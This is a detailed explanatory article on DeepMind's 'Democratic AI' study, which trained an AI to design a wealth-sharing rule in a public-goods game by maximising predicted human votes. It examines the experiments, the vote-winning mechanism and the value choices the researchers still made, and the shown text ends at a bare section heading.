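# Democratic AI: Raphael Köster and colleagues on aligning AI with human values by vote

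## The problem of choosing an AI's values, and the proposal to use votes

Democratic AI is a method for training an AI to design policies that a majority of people will vote for. A team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, proposed it as a way to align AI with human values without leaving the choice of values to researchers. Köster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) described the method in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, and tested it on the old political question of how people should divide wealth they create together.

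The author notes on the January 2022 preprint, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, list Raphael Köster, a cognitive neuroscientist by training, and Jan Balaguer as equal contributors. The corresponding author was Christopher Summerfield, who held posts at DeepMind and Oxford's department of experimental psychology. Oliver Hauser, an economist at the University of Exeter, was the only one of the eleven authors who did not work at DeepMind.

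### Dividing a profit

The blog post that Köster and colleagues published alongside the paper starts with a group of people who pool their money in an investment that pays off, and who must then decide how to share the proceeds. An equal split is simple, but some of them put in more than others. Paying people in proportion to what they put in seems fair, but they did not all start with the same means. If two people invest the same sum, but it is everything one of them has and only a fraction of what the other has, should they get the same amount back?

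Some invented numbers show how far apart the answers are. Anna has 10 coins and invests 4. Ben, Carla and Dev have 4 coins each: Ben invests all of them, Carla invests 2 and Dev invests nothing. The fund of 10 coins grows to 16. Three standard rules would pay it out like this:

| Rule | Anna (4 of 10) | Ben (4 of 4) | Carla (2 of 4) | Dev (0 of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (strict egalitarian) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
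| By coins invested (libertarian) | 6.4 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| By fraction of one's means invested (liberal egalitarian) | 3.4 | 8.4 | 4.2 | 0 |

If everyone gets an equal share, Dev, who invested nothing, ends up with 8 coins, while Ben, who invested everything, ends up with 4. Paying players by the number of coins they invested fixes that, but Anna then gets as much for investing less than half of her coins as Ben gets for investing all of his. Paying them by the fraction of their coins they invested rewards Ben's effort, but Anna gets back less than she put in. She may well keep her coins next time, which would leave less for everyone to share.

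Philosophers have defended all of these positions. Köster and colleagues cite Kai Nielsen for equal shares, Robert Nozick for returns based on contribution, and Ronald Dworkin for the view that people should answer for their choices but not for their starting advantages. Philosophers still disagree after decades of argument, which is part of why the team picked the question as a first test.

### The ideas behind the proposal

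Value alignment is the problem of building AI systems that act in line with what people want or value. Köster and colleagues define it slightly more narrowly, as the challenge of building AI systems whose behaviour people prefer. This definition helps their case because votes measure people's preferences more directly than their values.

Köster and colleagues trained their AI with reinforcement learning, in which the AI tries something, receives a score, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback*, a blog post about an earlier project, describes this as "an AI that learns by trial and error". Somebody has to decide what earns the score, which is the AI's objective, and a slightly wrong objective can lead to bad or dangerous behaviour. The standard example, which Fortune (2017) mentioned in an article on DeepMind's safety research, is the philosopher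 Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that follows its order to make paperclips to a monstrous extreme.

A mechanism is a rule that turns people's actions into outcomes. *Updates in Cooperative AI* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025), an announcement of a talk by Köster, lists auctions, elections, tax codes, pay scales and the order of authors' names on a paper as examples. Mechanism design is the part of economics that studies how to choose such rules so that self-interested people bring about a desired result. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Köster and colleagues, 2025), a later review of the field, illustrates this with a sealed-bid auction. If the winner pays their own bid, everyone has a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. If the winner instead pays the second-highest bid, bidders do best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to them, because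 their own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay.

Anna faces this kind of problem. A rule for sharing a fund also changes how much people put into it, so a designer cannot treat the 16 coins as fixed and look only for the fairest way to divide them.

Social choice theory is the study of rules for turning many people's preferences into one collective decision. Two such rules are majority vote and the Borda score, which adds up points from each voter's ranking of the options. With three or more options, the two rules can produce different winners from the same ballots.

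### The argument for votes

Suppose someone wants an AI to find a good rule for Anna and the others. Reinforcement learning needs a score, so someone must first define "good" in a form a computer can add up.

Researchers usually write the formula themselves. Researchers at the software company Salesforce did so for the AI Economist, an AI that set taxes in a simulated world where artificial workers gathered wood and stone and built houses. Tacchetti and colleagues explain that its objective was productivity multiplied by equality. Both are sensible goals, but the researchers could instead have chosen, for example, to raise the income of the poorest worker as much as possible. A researcher with different politics would have written a different formula and quite possibly got a different tax code. In the original study, the AI chose marginal rates above 50% for every income level and as high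 as 80% for people on lower incomes, which Tacchetti and colleagues think unlikely to be politically palatable. They raise the case mainly to warn that simulated workers may not behave like real ones, which is a separate problem from the choice of objective. Still, it shows that an AI can do well by its formula and produce a policy that hardly anyone would vote for.

People disagree about what should go into a formula, so a better one would not settle the matter. Köster and colleagues call this a key hurdle for value alignment, because society includes many views and it is unclear whose preferences an AI should follow. They note that even experts often disagree about which mechanisms make a society fair or efficient.

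So whoever writes the objective takes a side. Köster and colleagues add that AI researchers are a poor choice to write it, since they may be biased or unrepresentative of the wider population. Even a scrupulous researcher would have to decide how much output a given amount of equality is worth, which is what people disagree about.

Societies can already settle such arguments by voting, without first agreeing on a theory of justice. People vote to elect representatives, decide public policy and reach legal judgements. Ben might back a rule because it pays him well and Carla because she finds it just, and their votes count the same. Köster and colleagues therefore propose to make votes the AI's objective. The AI suggests a rule, is scored by the number of votes the rule wins, and adjusts the rule to win more, so no one has to define fairness for it.

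An ordinary poll could also show which of the three rules in the table people like best, but it could not uncover a rule that nobody had thought to put on the ballot. Köster and colleagues argue that the most popular policy might be one of the standard three or a different one, and that there are too many possible rules for traditional behavioural experiments to search. An AI can search them, and theirs found a rule that players preferred overall to each of the standard ones.

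Matt Clifford, in the newsletter *TiB 223*, contrasts the work with the AI Economist, saying that DeepMind aimed to optimise for democratic consent rather than for any particular policy outcome. Köster and colleagues claim only that their approach relieves researchers of the burden of choosing a "domain-specific" objective. The DeepMind researchers did not have to decide what equality is worth when four people share a fund, but they still had to decide who would vote, and on what.

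### From popular to fair

In the blog post, Köster and colleagues go further, writing that learning from votes may make AI systems less likely to adopt policies that are "unsafe or unfair". Hauser repeated the claim in the University of Exeter's press release, *‘Democratic AI’ makes more favoured economic policy decisions*, but called the approach "only a prototype". Also echoing the blog post, Hauser said that the method keeps humans "in the loop" because the AI found its policies only by learning to maximise human votes.

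This claim is harder to defend, because votes show the AI which rule people like. They show that the rule is fair only if fairness is whatever most people would vote for, and Köster and colleagues don't believe that, since they acknowledge that a majority can do well at a minority's expense. Clifford raises another worry, which he credits to David Dalrymple, that what people want can differ from what is good for them, and an AI that learns to supply only what they want could fail in dangerous ways.

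The risk that a popular rule is harmful seems to depend on the case. After ten rounds of sharing coins, players know pretty well what a rule has done for them, so a popular rule is unlikely to be secretly harmful. The risk is much greater when the harm comes late or falls on people who have no vote, as with a pension system or a fishery.

The best defense of the proposal is that these objections apply equally to elections, and few people conclude that a committee of engineers should write the laws instead. Someone has to choose an AI's objective. A popular vote can go wrong, but so can a formula written by a few researchers, and the people who live with that formula had no say in it.

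### Earlier work on learning from people

Köster and colleagues describe their 2022 method as an extension of earlier participatory work, in which people helped to set an AI's objective. They cite a 2017 project by DeepMind and OpenAI on learning from human preferences, in which people without technical training taught an AI by saying, as Fortune put it, "which of two proposed behaviors is better." Half an hour of this was sometimes enough, and one simulated robot learned to do backflips. The paper also cites WeBuildAI (2019), in which the people affected by an algorithm for distributing donations helped to shape it, and a voting-based system for ethical decisions (2018) that Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues applied to the dilemmas of self-driving cars.

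Democratic AI differs from these in what people judged. Its voters played under two sharing rules, one after the other, with real money at stake, and then chose the one they wanted to play under again, instead of comparing clips of a robot or ranking answers to a hypothetical dilemma. This is an advantage because, as Tacchetti and colleagues point out, the preferences people report do not always match the ones their behaviour reveals.

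### Proposing policies without governing

Press coverage made the work sound like a plan to put AI in charge. Vice ran the headline *Google’s ‘Democratic AI’ Is Better at Redistributing Wealth Than America*, a claim that no experiment with groups of four players could support, although the article itself notes that the researchers were not proposing government by AI. Balaguer told Vice that this was "fundamental research" in a "toy domain", about how to align an AI with a whole group of people and how to represent people in simulations. He had larger hopes for it, though. He said that many of humanity's problems are not just technological and require people to coordinate, and that an AI meant to help with them "needs to learn directly about human values".

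The authors' wording grew more modest over the first half of 2022. The abstract of Köster's February talk to the Metagovernance Seminar, a series for people who study or run online communities, ended with the same line as the preprint: Democratic AI "may be a promising method for value-aligned policy innovation". In the July journal article, they called it "a proof of concept".

In the journal article, Köster and colleagues write that their results do not imply support for "AI government", by which they mean autonomous agents making policy decisions without human intervention. They call Democratic AI a research methodology, "not a recipe for deploying AI in the public sphere". They rely on a distinction from the study of bureaucracy between developing a policy and implementing it. An AI might help develop a policy, but elected human representatives remain responsible for implementing it and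 can reject it.

Köster and colleagues also leave open whether people would trust an AI in this role. The players did not know whether a human or a machine was dividing their money, and the researchers concede that some might have preferred a human referee simply because it was human. Three years later, Tacchetti and colleagues wrote that most research of this kind was still at the proof-of-concept stage, and noted the fear of an "algocracy", a society whose rules are made by machines rather than by its citizens' votes.

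The disclaimer limits what a vote in the game can prove. The voters were paid volunteers from crowdsourcing websites who were choosing a rule for a few more rounds of play. Their votes can show that a rule is worth considering, but they don't give it authority over people who didn't play.

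## How votes trained the AI, and which rule people preferred

Köster and colleagues recruited players in Britain and the United States and put them into live groups of four. A session took 20 to 30 minutes and paid up to £8, including a bonus that grew with the coins a player earned.

### The game

At the start of each round, every player receives an endowment of coins and privately decides how many to put into a common fund. The rest stay in a private account and earn nothing. The fund grows by a factor of 1.6, and whichever mechanism is in use, shown to players as the "referee", divides it among the four of them. After each round, a results screen shows them what everyone contributed and received.

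One person in each group, the head player, gets an endowment of 10 coins a round. The three tail players get equal endowments of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each, depending on the group. The four endowments are written as a list, such as (10, 4, 4, 4). The head player is chosen at random, and endowments stay fixed for the whole session.

Each session began with ten practice rounds under equal shares. The group then played ten rounds with referee A and ten with referee B, and each player voted for the referee they wanted for four more paid rounds. Nobody explained either referee's rule, so players had to infer it from their payouts.

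A referee could not add coins to the fund or hold any back, so a rule could make the group richer only by getting people to contribute more. Each contributed coin became 1.6 coins, while coins kept in private accounts did not grow.

### What each rule does to the head player

If the head player contributes 5 coins and each tail player contributes all 4 in a round with endowments of (10, 4, 4, 4), the 17 coins grow to 27.2.

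| Rule | Payout to head player | Payout to each tail player | Head player's total, with the 5 coins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

The head player gave half of their endowment and the others gave all of theirs, so under the liberal egalitarian rule the head player gets half as much as each of the others, or one seventh of the fund.

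That makes 8.9 coins for the round, when contributing nothing would have left the head player with 10. If the head player contributed everything, the fund would grow to 35.2, but their quarter of it would be only 8.8. As long as the tail players give all they have, the head player earns the most by keeping all 10 coins. A head player who notices this stops contributing, the fund shrinks to 19.2, and the tail players get 6.4 each instead of 7.8. That is no more than they would get under the libertarian rule, even though this rule had looked best for them.

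The problem shrinks as the group becomes more equal. If everyone gives everything, the liberal egalitarian rule splits the fund equally among the four players. The head player's quarter is 6.4 coins when the tail players have 2 each, 8.8 when they have 4, 11.2 when they have 6 and 13.6 when they have 8. So in these cases the head player earns more by giving everything than by keeping the 10 coins only if the tail players have 6 or more.

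Equal shares discourage both rich and poor players from contributing, because each coin a player puts in the fund returns only 0.4 coins to that player. Players do best by giving nothing and taking a share of what the others contribute. Under the libertarian rule, each coin returns 1.6 coins to its contributor, so players do best by giving everything. But if the head player starts a round with 10 coins and the three tail players with 4 each, the head player then ends with 16 coins and each tail player with 6.4.

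In Köster and colleagues' first experiment, with 756 players, contributions fell over the ten rounds under equal shares and rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players with 2 or 4 coins quickly learned to contribute more, while the head player's contributions stayed flat. Head players also gave less under this rule when the other players were poorer. These responses were in the direction the arithmetic predicts but weaker, since head players on average held steady instead of dropping to zero.

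To win an election in this game, a rule has to please the tail players, who have three of the four votes, without discouraging the head player from contributing. When the endowments are (10, 2, 2, 2), the head player holds 10 of the 16 coins.

### Training on predicted votes

Köster and colleagues built a simulated electorate to train the AI, because training it on live players would have been far too slow and expensive. They started from 4,809 ten-round games that people had played in pilot studies under many different rules and endowments.

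The team used these games to train the virtual players, neural networks that imitate how people played. A virtual player receives the endowments, contributions and payouts of all four players in the last round, and has a memory of earlier rounds. It predicts how likely a person in that seat is to contribute each number of coins from 0 to 10. To predict votes, the team used a formula in which a virtual player tends to prefer the referee that paid it more relative to its endowment.

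Another neural network, the designer, produced the rule. It takes in each player's endowment and contribution for the current round, along with the fraction contributed, and puts out four shares that add up to the whole fund. In each training step, the computer played 512 games under the designer's current rule and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule, a rival that had won a simulated tournament. Pairing the games gave 2,048 predicted votes. The computer then worked out which small changes to the network would have raised the predicted vote, and made them. It repeated this process for 10,000 steps in all.

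A change to the rule affects votes in two ways. It changes what players receive this round, which is simple to calculate, and what they contribute in later rounds, which is harder to calculate because the virtual players' choices involve chance. The training method estimates the second effect by checking which contributions tended to go with more votes and adjusting the rule to make those contributions more likely. Without this step, the designer could have learned to give the head player's money to the majority without accounting for the resulting drop in contributions.

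When training ended, the team froze the network and had new people play under its rule and a rival rule. The team added these games to the data for building better virtual players, then repeated the cycle.

### The rule that came out

The result was the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism, or HCRM. Like the liberal egalitarian rule, it pays people according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half. In the blog post, Köster and colleagues add that it rewards the more generous players especially well, which may encourage others to follow.

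Suppose the head player at (10, 4, 4, 4) contributes only 2 coins while the others contribute everything. The liberal egalitarian rule pays back 1.4 coins, so the head player loses 0.6. Under the HCRM, the head player loses nearly all of the 2 coins, so a head player who contributes at all has good reason to contribute a lot.

The HCRM uses only information from the current round, so a player who gave nothing in round three faces no penalty for it in round four. The rule also treats all four seats alike. Because earlier rounds don't matter, Köster and colleagues could draw the whole rule as a set of two-dimensional charts, with the head player's contribution on one axis and the tail players' average contribution on the other.

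The votes do not quite support Köster and colleagues' conclusion that people facing this kind of dilemma prefer rules that punish free riders. After voting, players answered seven questions about the two referees, and by far the best predictor of a player's vote was which referee they expected to do better under personally. In the preprint, the researchers call the voting "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested". Players may have liked the punishment itself or just the larger fund it produced.

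### The HCRM against the standard rules

In the second experiment, new groups voted between the HCRM and one of the three standard rules. The HCRM won 66.2% of votes against strict egalitarian, 60.8% against libertarian and 54.5% against liberal egalitarian. All three leads were statistically significant after a correction for the tendency of the four people in a game to vote alike. The article gives the liberal egalitarian result as 951 of 1,744 votes, but the table in the preprint adds up to 951 of 1,768, or 53.8%, and only that total fits the reported number of participants.

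The same table gives the HCRM's share of the vote for each set of endowments. The last column covers a contest in the third experiment between the HCRM and a rule trained on "rational" players.

| Endowments | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against the rational-player rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 56.8% | 62.2% | 43.5% | 55.4% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 70.3% | 66.7% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
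| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 66.7% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 68.8% | 57.5% | 51.1% | 64.5% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 70.7% | 59.8% | 64.5% | 48.0% |

The HCRM beat the strict egalitarian and libertarian rules whatever coins players started with. Its lead over the liberal egalitarian rule is much less secure, and a good part of it comes from groups in which everyone started with 10 coins. In those groups the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical, because players who contribute the same number of coins also contribute the same fraction of what they have. Tacchetti and colleagues explain that the AI learned to overpay contributors there, presumably so that players would find out sooner that contributing pays. That is an improvement, but it has nothing to do with sharing between rich and poor. Without the equal groups, the HCRM won 711 of 1,396 votes against the liberal egalitarian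 rule, or 50.9%. The two rules were practically tied on the question the project set out to answer, which was how to share when people start with different means.

At (10, 2, 2, 2), the most unequal setting, the HCRM probably lost, taking 162 of 372 votes (43.5%). The journal article does not report this figure in its text. It combines the two most unequal settings, which gives 47.4%, and reports no reliable difference (P = 0.897). But the test was one-tailed and checked only whether the HCRM had done better than an even split, so even a heavy defeat would have produced a high P value. If all 372 votes were independent, a result at least this far from even would occur by chance only about 1.5% of the time. The votes were not independent, and this is the worst of five results, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, though it still points to a loss.

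Köster and colleagues had some warning of this from their simulations. They write in the preprint that liberal egalitarian was optimal at (10, 2, 2, 2), although their table of simulated votes gives the HCRM 51.3% there. In every setting, the HCRM won 51% to 52% of simulated votes against liberal egalitarian, while its share of real votes ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%. The simulations correctly predicted the overall winner but poorly predicted where the HCRM would be popular.

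A follow-up suggests that at least the threshold was not a chance result. In *HCMD-zero*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) started from an untrained network and gave it no rival rule to beat. People played two games under the same version of the rule and voted for the game they preferred. The games differed only in how people happened to play, but the votes still showed what kind of game people liked, and the team used those votes to train the next version. After seven cycles with 1,656 participants, the network had learned a similar rule, again with a level below which contributions earned almost nothing. It won 54.3% of votes against liberal egalitarian, a result just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

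### Training without human data

In the third experiment, Köster and colleagues tested whether imitating real people was unnecessary because players learn to maximise their earnings. They trained a second rule on simulated rational players who knew the sharing rule exactly. Each began with a random level of generosity and, after every round, shifted its contribution in whichever direction would have earned it more, assuming the others' contributions stayed the same. The rational players voted by the same formula as the virtual players that imitated people, so the two groups differed only in how they contributed.

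Real people preferred the HCRM to the rational-player rule by 421 votes to 315, or 57.2%. With unequal endowments, the rational-player rule paid out mainly to the tail players, who cast three of the four votes, and little to the head player. But real head players soon stopped contributing, and even the tail players ended up worse off. A plausible explanation is that a simulated player that considers only the next small step will keep contributing as long as one more coin brings a gain, even under a rule that leaves it badly off overall, while a person can consider the overall result and quit.

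The extent of the failure varied with the endowments. At (10, 4, 4, 4) the HCRM won only 51.4% of votes, and with equal endowments the two rules were about level. Köster and colleagues conclude that human data "may be crucial" when AI designs mechanisms.

A result from the same group complicates this. In their 2025 review, Tacchetti and colleagues describe bilevel optimisation, a method that trains players and rule in nested loops. In the inner loop, simulated players adapt to a fixed rule. In the outer loop, the computer adjusts the rule based on the whole course of that adaptation, then starts again with new players. This keeps the rule from being fitted to behaviour that has already changed. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022) used the method on the investment game with self-interested simulated players and no human data. They then tested the rule on 236 groups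 of real people, with endowments in the proportions 10, 5, 4 and 3. Players earned more in total under this rule than under any of the three standard rules, much as the simulations had predicted.

The simulated players in the two studies were much alike, so the difference probably comes from the objective. *The Good Shepherd* trained its rule to maximise total earnings. In this game, total earnings are the endowments plus 0.6 coins for every coin contributed, so who gets the money matters only if it affects contributions. Training a rule to win votes rewards taking money from the head player to benefit three voters, which training for total earnings does not. The vote-trained rule must therefore be tuned to how much it can take before a real person stops contributing.

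So simulated self-interest may be enough for a rule that only has to raise contributions, but the evidence is weak. Many participants dropped out, and a program filled in random moves for them. Balaguer and colleagues removed those responses, which were 39% of the total, but the people left in those groups had still been playing partly against random moves. The study also compared earnings, so it does not show that anyone would have voted for the rule.

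### The HCRM against human referees

In the last experiment, Köster and colleagues tested whether people could do the AI's job. They recruited 61 former players as referees, trained them for up to an hour and paid them £2 for every vote they won. The referees practised on three ten-round games with virtual players, and after each game they learned how many votes they would have received. They then shared out the fund for real groups at (10, 4, 4, 4), a setting that had been difficult for the HCRM.

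The players in those groups also played under the HCRM, and 62.4% of them preferred it. Speed does not explain the result, because the team had slowed the HCRM to match human decision times, and it averaged 40 seconds a round compared with 33 for the referees.

The human referees responded less to what people contributed. They were reluctant to give the head player a very low payout, and they gave tail players too little credit for putting in most of what they had. They seem to have been swayed more by how many coins a player contributed than by what share of the player's coins that was. A tail player who contributes all 4 coins still adds less to the fund than a head player who contributes half.

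The human referees had one advantage over the HCRM, because they could remember earlier rounds and reward or punish players accordingly. But the designer network had trained on about five million simulated games under its own rule, while the referees had trained on three games. Köster and colleagues answer that the referees brought a lifetime's experience of fair and unfair treatment, and they consider them a strong test. The HCRM beat amateurs with an hour's training, but it is still unknown how it would do against someone who had studied the game for a month, or an economist who had read the pilot data.

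## Which values the researchers still had to choose

Voting did relieve the researchers of one important part of choosing an objective. They didn't tell the AI to reward people for giving a large fraction of what they had, or to punish free riders. They scored it on the number of predicted votes, and the resulting mechanism, the HCRM, did both.

The AI's punishment of low contributors is a more impressive discovery than its rewarding players in proportion to the share of their funds they gave. That share was among the network's inputs, and training pushed the network to match the liberal egalitarian rule, which pays by exactly that share. None of the rules the researchers had written cut off players who gave less than about half of their funds, so the AI must have found that by searching for a policy that would win votes.

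The researchers chose most of the other values themselves. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum argues that anyone who builds an AI to follow society's combined views still has to decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what they are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Baum argues that designers can't look up the answers, because society has no single combined view. The philosopher Iason Gabriel makes the same point in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), which Köster and colleagues cite when they introduce the problem of disagreement. Köster and colleagues chose majority rule for aggregation, and settled standing and measurement in the details of the experiment.

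### The players and the game

The choice of endowments probably affected the result most. Suppose one player starts with 10 coins, the other three start with 4 each, and everyone contributes everything. The libertarian rule pays the first player 16 coins and the others 6.4 each, while the liberal egalitarian rule pays everyone 8.8. Three of the four players earn more under the liberal egalitarian rule, so it would win if they voted for their own earnings. If three players instead start with 10 coins and one with 4, the libertarian rule pays 16 coins to each of the three and 6.4 to the fourth, while the liberal egalitarian rule pays everyone 13.6. Three of the four now earn more under the libertarian rule, so it would win instead.

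Köster and colleagues say they chose endowments to resemble real income distributions, in which the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged. That is sensible, but it means the researchers decided which side would have the majority. The virtual players had learned partly from 300 pilot games with endowments of (10, 9, 8, 3), where one poor player faced three richer ones, but the designer network never had to win votes in such a group.

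The computer also assigned the 10 coins at random. People might vote differently if the head player had earned them, which matters to anyone who thinks wealth can be deserved. And the referee could share out only the common fund, not the coins players kept in private accounts, whereas a tax authority can also take money that people don't volunteer.

Every session presented equal shares as the norm. Players practised under that rule, and afterwards the results screen showed what an equal split would have paid next to the referee's changes. Köster and colleagues checked whether this mattered by adding a block of libertarian rounds after the practice. They write that people played almost identically in the conditions they checked and still preferred the AI's rule, but they do not report the figures.

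The voters were users of two crowdsourcing websites in Britain and the United States, and the team recorded no personal information about them. Köster and colleagues had argued that AI researchers may be unrepresentative of the wider population. Thousands of paid volunteers are surely a broader group than eleven authors, but nobody can say how much broader without data on their age, income or politics.

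### Values built into the network

The designer network's architecture handles all four players in the same way, so it could not produce a rule that depended on a player's seat, such as "never pay player 2". The researchers imposed this principle of equal treatment without a vote, though most people would approve of it.

Köster and colleagues also gave the network no memory. They write that they "deliberately hampered" it so that people could understand the resulting rule and so that it could not track anyone's history. Transparency and privacy are good reasons, but this choice meant that the voters never compared the AI's rule with one that penalizes or rewards people for their past behavior.

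Finally, the researchers decided how to select the rival rule that the AI had to beat in training. They defined a family of rules with two adjustable settings. One determines how much a player's payout depends on their own contribution rather than on other people's, and the other determines whether contributions count in coins or as a fraction of endowment. The three standard rules all belong to this family. The team ran simulated elections among the rules in this family and used the winner, liberal egalitarian, as the rival.

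In the preprint, Köster and colleagues present this as a safeguard, writing that "humans retain control in part by specifying the competitors". They are probably right that someone should have such control. But if researchers keep control over the outcome, it is hard to claim that the method relieves them of choosing values.

### The formula that stood in for the voters

The least visible choice was the voting model, which predicted how each virtual player would vote. For each referee, take the player's payout in every round, divide it by the player's endowment, and add up the ten results. Call the totals R(A) and R(B). The probability that the player votes for referee A is then

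p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (R(A) − R(B))))

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. If the totals are equal, the player is equally likely to vote either way. The slope, 1.4, sets how sharply the probability changes with the difference.

Suppose a tail player has an endowment of 4, and referee A pays them two coins more over the whole game than referee B does. The difference relative to the endowment is 2/4, or 0.5. Multiplying this by 1.4 gives 0.7, which the formula converts to a 67% chance of a vote for A. If A pays the head player, whose endowment is 10, two coins less than B does, the relative difference is −2/10, or −0.2, and the chance of a vote for A is 43%.

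| Endowment | Support for A if it pays 2 coins more | Support for A if it pays 2 coins less |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 57% | 43% |

Taking two coins from the head player and giving them to one such tail player therefore gains 17 percentage points of support and loses only 7. If the formula had counted plain coins, the two would have cancelled out. A coin counts 2.5 times as much for a tail player with 4 coins as for the head player, and five times as much for one with only 2. Before the AI had learned anything, its score already leaned toward the kind of sharing that liberal egalitarians favour.

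The formula also favours rules that get players to contribute more, even when the voter gains nothing by it, because it counts what players receive from the fund but not what they keep. For example, a tail player with 4 coins might contribute nothing under referee B, receive 2 coins and finish with 6. Under referee A, the same player might contribute all 4, receive 6 and also finish with 6. The player is no better off under referee A, but the formula gives referee A an 80% chance of the vote.

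The researchers used the same formula to decide the simulated elections that picked the rival, so any error in predicting what voters wanted would affect both the choice of opponent and the scoring of the contest. In the University of Exeter press release, Hauser said the AI learned "to maximise human votes", but during training it maximised predicted votes, using a formula the researchers wrote.

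### Checking the formula against real votes

One reply is that the researchers took the formula from human behaviour. Köster and colleagues report that in their pilot studies, payouts relative to endowment were the strongest predictor of people's votes. They also found that a wide range of slopes led to similar rules, so little seems to depend on the exact value of 1.4. If people really do judge a payout against what they started with, the extra weight on a poor player's coin comes from the voters, and the researchers only formalized it.

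This can be checked using the preprint, in which Köster and colleagues tested how well three things predicted the votes in their second and third experiments: the player's relative payout, their absolute payout in coins, and the group's total contributions. Total contributions made no significant difference in any comparison. The t-statistics for the other two, which measure how clearly an effect stands out from chance, were as follows.

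| HCRM against | Relative payout | Absolute payout |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.7 | 1.93 (not significant) |
| Libertarian | 2.45 | 3.72 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 4.15 | 5.31 |
| Rational-player rule | 3.41 | 1.29 (not significant) |

Relative payout mattered in all four comparisons, which supports including it. But absolute payout has the larger t-statistic in two of them, including the contest with liberal egalitarian that the AI had trained for. Köster and colleagues still describe relative payout as the strongest predictor in all four, perhaps because they are going by the size of the estimated effects, which can rank differently from t-statistics. Either way, the table doesn't justify leaving out absolute payout, and a formula that used both would have put less extra weight on the poorer players' coins.

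People voted for the HCRM over the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules more often than payouts and contributions could explain. Köster and colleagues attribute this to factors missing from their analysis, and answers to their questionnaire explain some of it.

Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that combining people's views can't replace moral judgement and "merely relocates it", often opaquely. The voting model is a good example of this relocation. The AI Economist's designers had to state explicitly how much weight to give equality, whereas here the weight of a poor player's coin follows from dividing by endowment. "Opaquely" is a bit harsh, since Köster and colleagues published the formula and their data. But a reader who knew only that the AI had learned from votes wouldn't guess that the model included this weighting.

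### Values or self-interest

Even a perfect prediction of votes would not show what players were expressing with them. After voting and before the last four rounds, players said which referee would lead to everyone doing better, which would lead to them personally doing better, and which would lead to the majority doing better. They also said which was fairer, better at encouraging collaboration, more lenient, and more transparent or predictable.

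Every answer except the one about leniency helped to predict the vote, including the one about fairness. But the answer about doing better individually had a t-statistic of about 26, far above the rest. The analysis of payouts supports this, since the predictions fitted the votes less well when Köster and colleagues added inequality within the group or what other players received.

The simplest reading is that most people voted for the referee that paid them better. This is not certain, because people who have just voted may give answers that justify their choice, and a player may sincerely think a rule fair because it rewards what that player did. On that reading, the AI learned mainly about people's interests from the votes, and whether it produced a fair rule depended on whose interests were in the majority. That depended in turn on the endowments, which the researchers chose.

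Players also had no chance to talk before voting. In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) give Democratic AI as one of three examples of AI researchers using the idea of democracy too loosely. They object that democracy involves more than finding the most popular policy. In deliberative theories of democracy, people exchange reasons and may change their minds. An algorithm that adds up existing preferences arguably leaves no room for this. With discussion, a head player might have persuaded the others that accepting a lower share would mean a bigger fund, or the others might have shamed the head player into giving more. Tacchetti and colleagues later conceded that training on votes gives "only a limited version of democracy" and overlooks deliberation.

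The researchers also did not explain the rules to participants. Köster and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes respond differently to a rule they have read about than to one they have learned from experience. They defend their choice by arguing that an AI's rule may be impossible to put into words, and that the results would depend on the researcher's wording. That is a fair defence, but it also shows that there was no neutral way to ask people which rule they preferred.

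### HCMD-zero

Balaguer and colleagues designed the follow-up, HCMD-zero, to remove as many of these choices as they could. It started with a random rule and refined it over seven cycles of human votes. The network competed only against copies of itself, so no one had to pick a rival for training.

The researchers also dropped the hand-written voting formula. The new model used every player's endowment, contribution and payout over ten rounds, 120 numbers in all, and learned from real votes how much weight to give each. In principle, it could capture people's concern for what others receive.

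The new model adds up its weighted inputs, with the same weights for every voter, so as Balaguer and colleagues describe it, an extra coin counts the same for a voter with 2 coins as for one with 10. Although this removed the old formula's extra weight on poor players' coins, the network still arrived at a rule much like the HCRM. The rule also grew harsher on free riders over successive cycles. With tail endowments of 8, a head player who gave nothing while the others gave 2 coins each received about 17% of the fund after the fourth cycle and 6.1% after the seventh. The extra weight therefore probably doesn't explain the HCRM, and having three poorer voters for every rich one may have been enough to produce it.

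HCMD-zero used about a quarter as many games as the original project, and the study cost about $40,000. Tacchetti and colleagues credit it with avoiding "all need for researcher intuitions about what might make a good mechanism". That is true of the rival and largely true of the voting model. But the researchers kept the same game and five sets of endowments, and they again recruited players through a crowdsourcing website and gave the network no memory. In the same review, Tacchetti and colleagues say that researchers who train an AI on human preferences must still decide which groups to sample and how to combine their preferences.

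Outside the laboratory, people would again have to make some of the choices that were discarded. A random rule does little harm when it divides a few coins, but it could do serious harm if it set pensions for a year so that researchers could see how people voted. Balaguer and colleagues say that their method is viable only where it is safe to gather data under unfinished policies, and that real problems may require researchers to restrict the possible rules in advance. Someone would then have to decide which rules are too harmful to try.

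### A later project without votes

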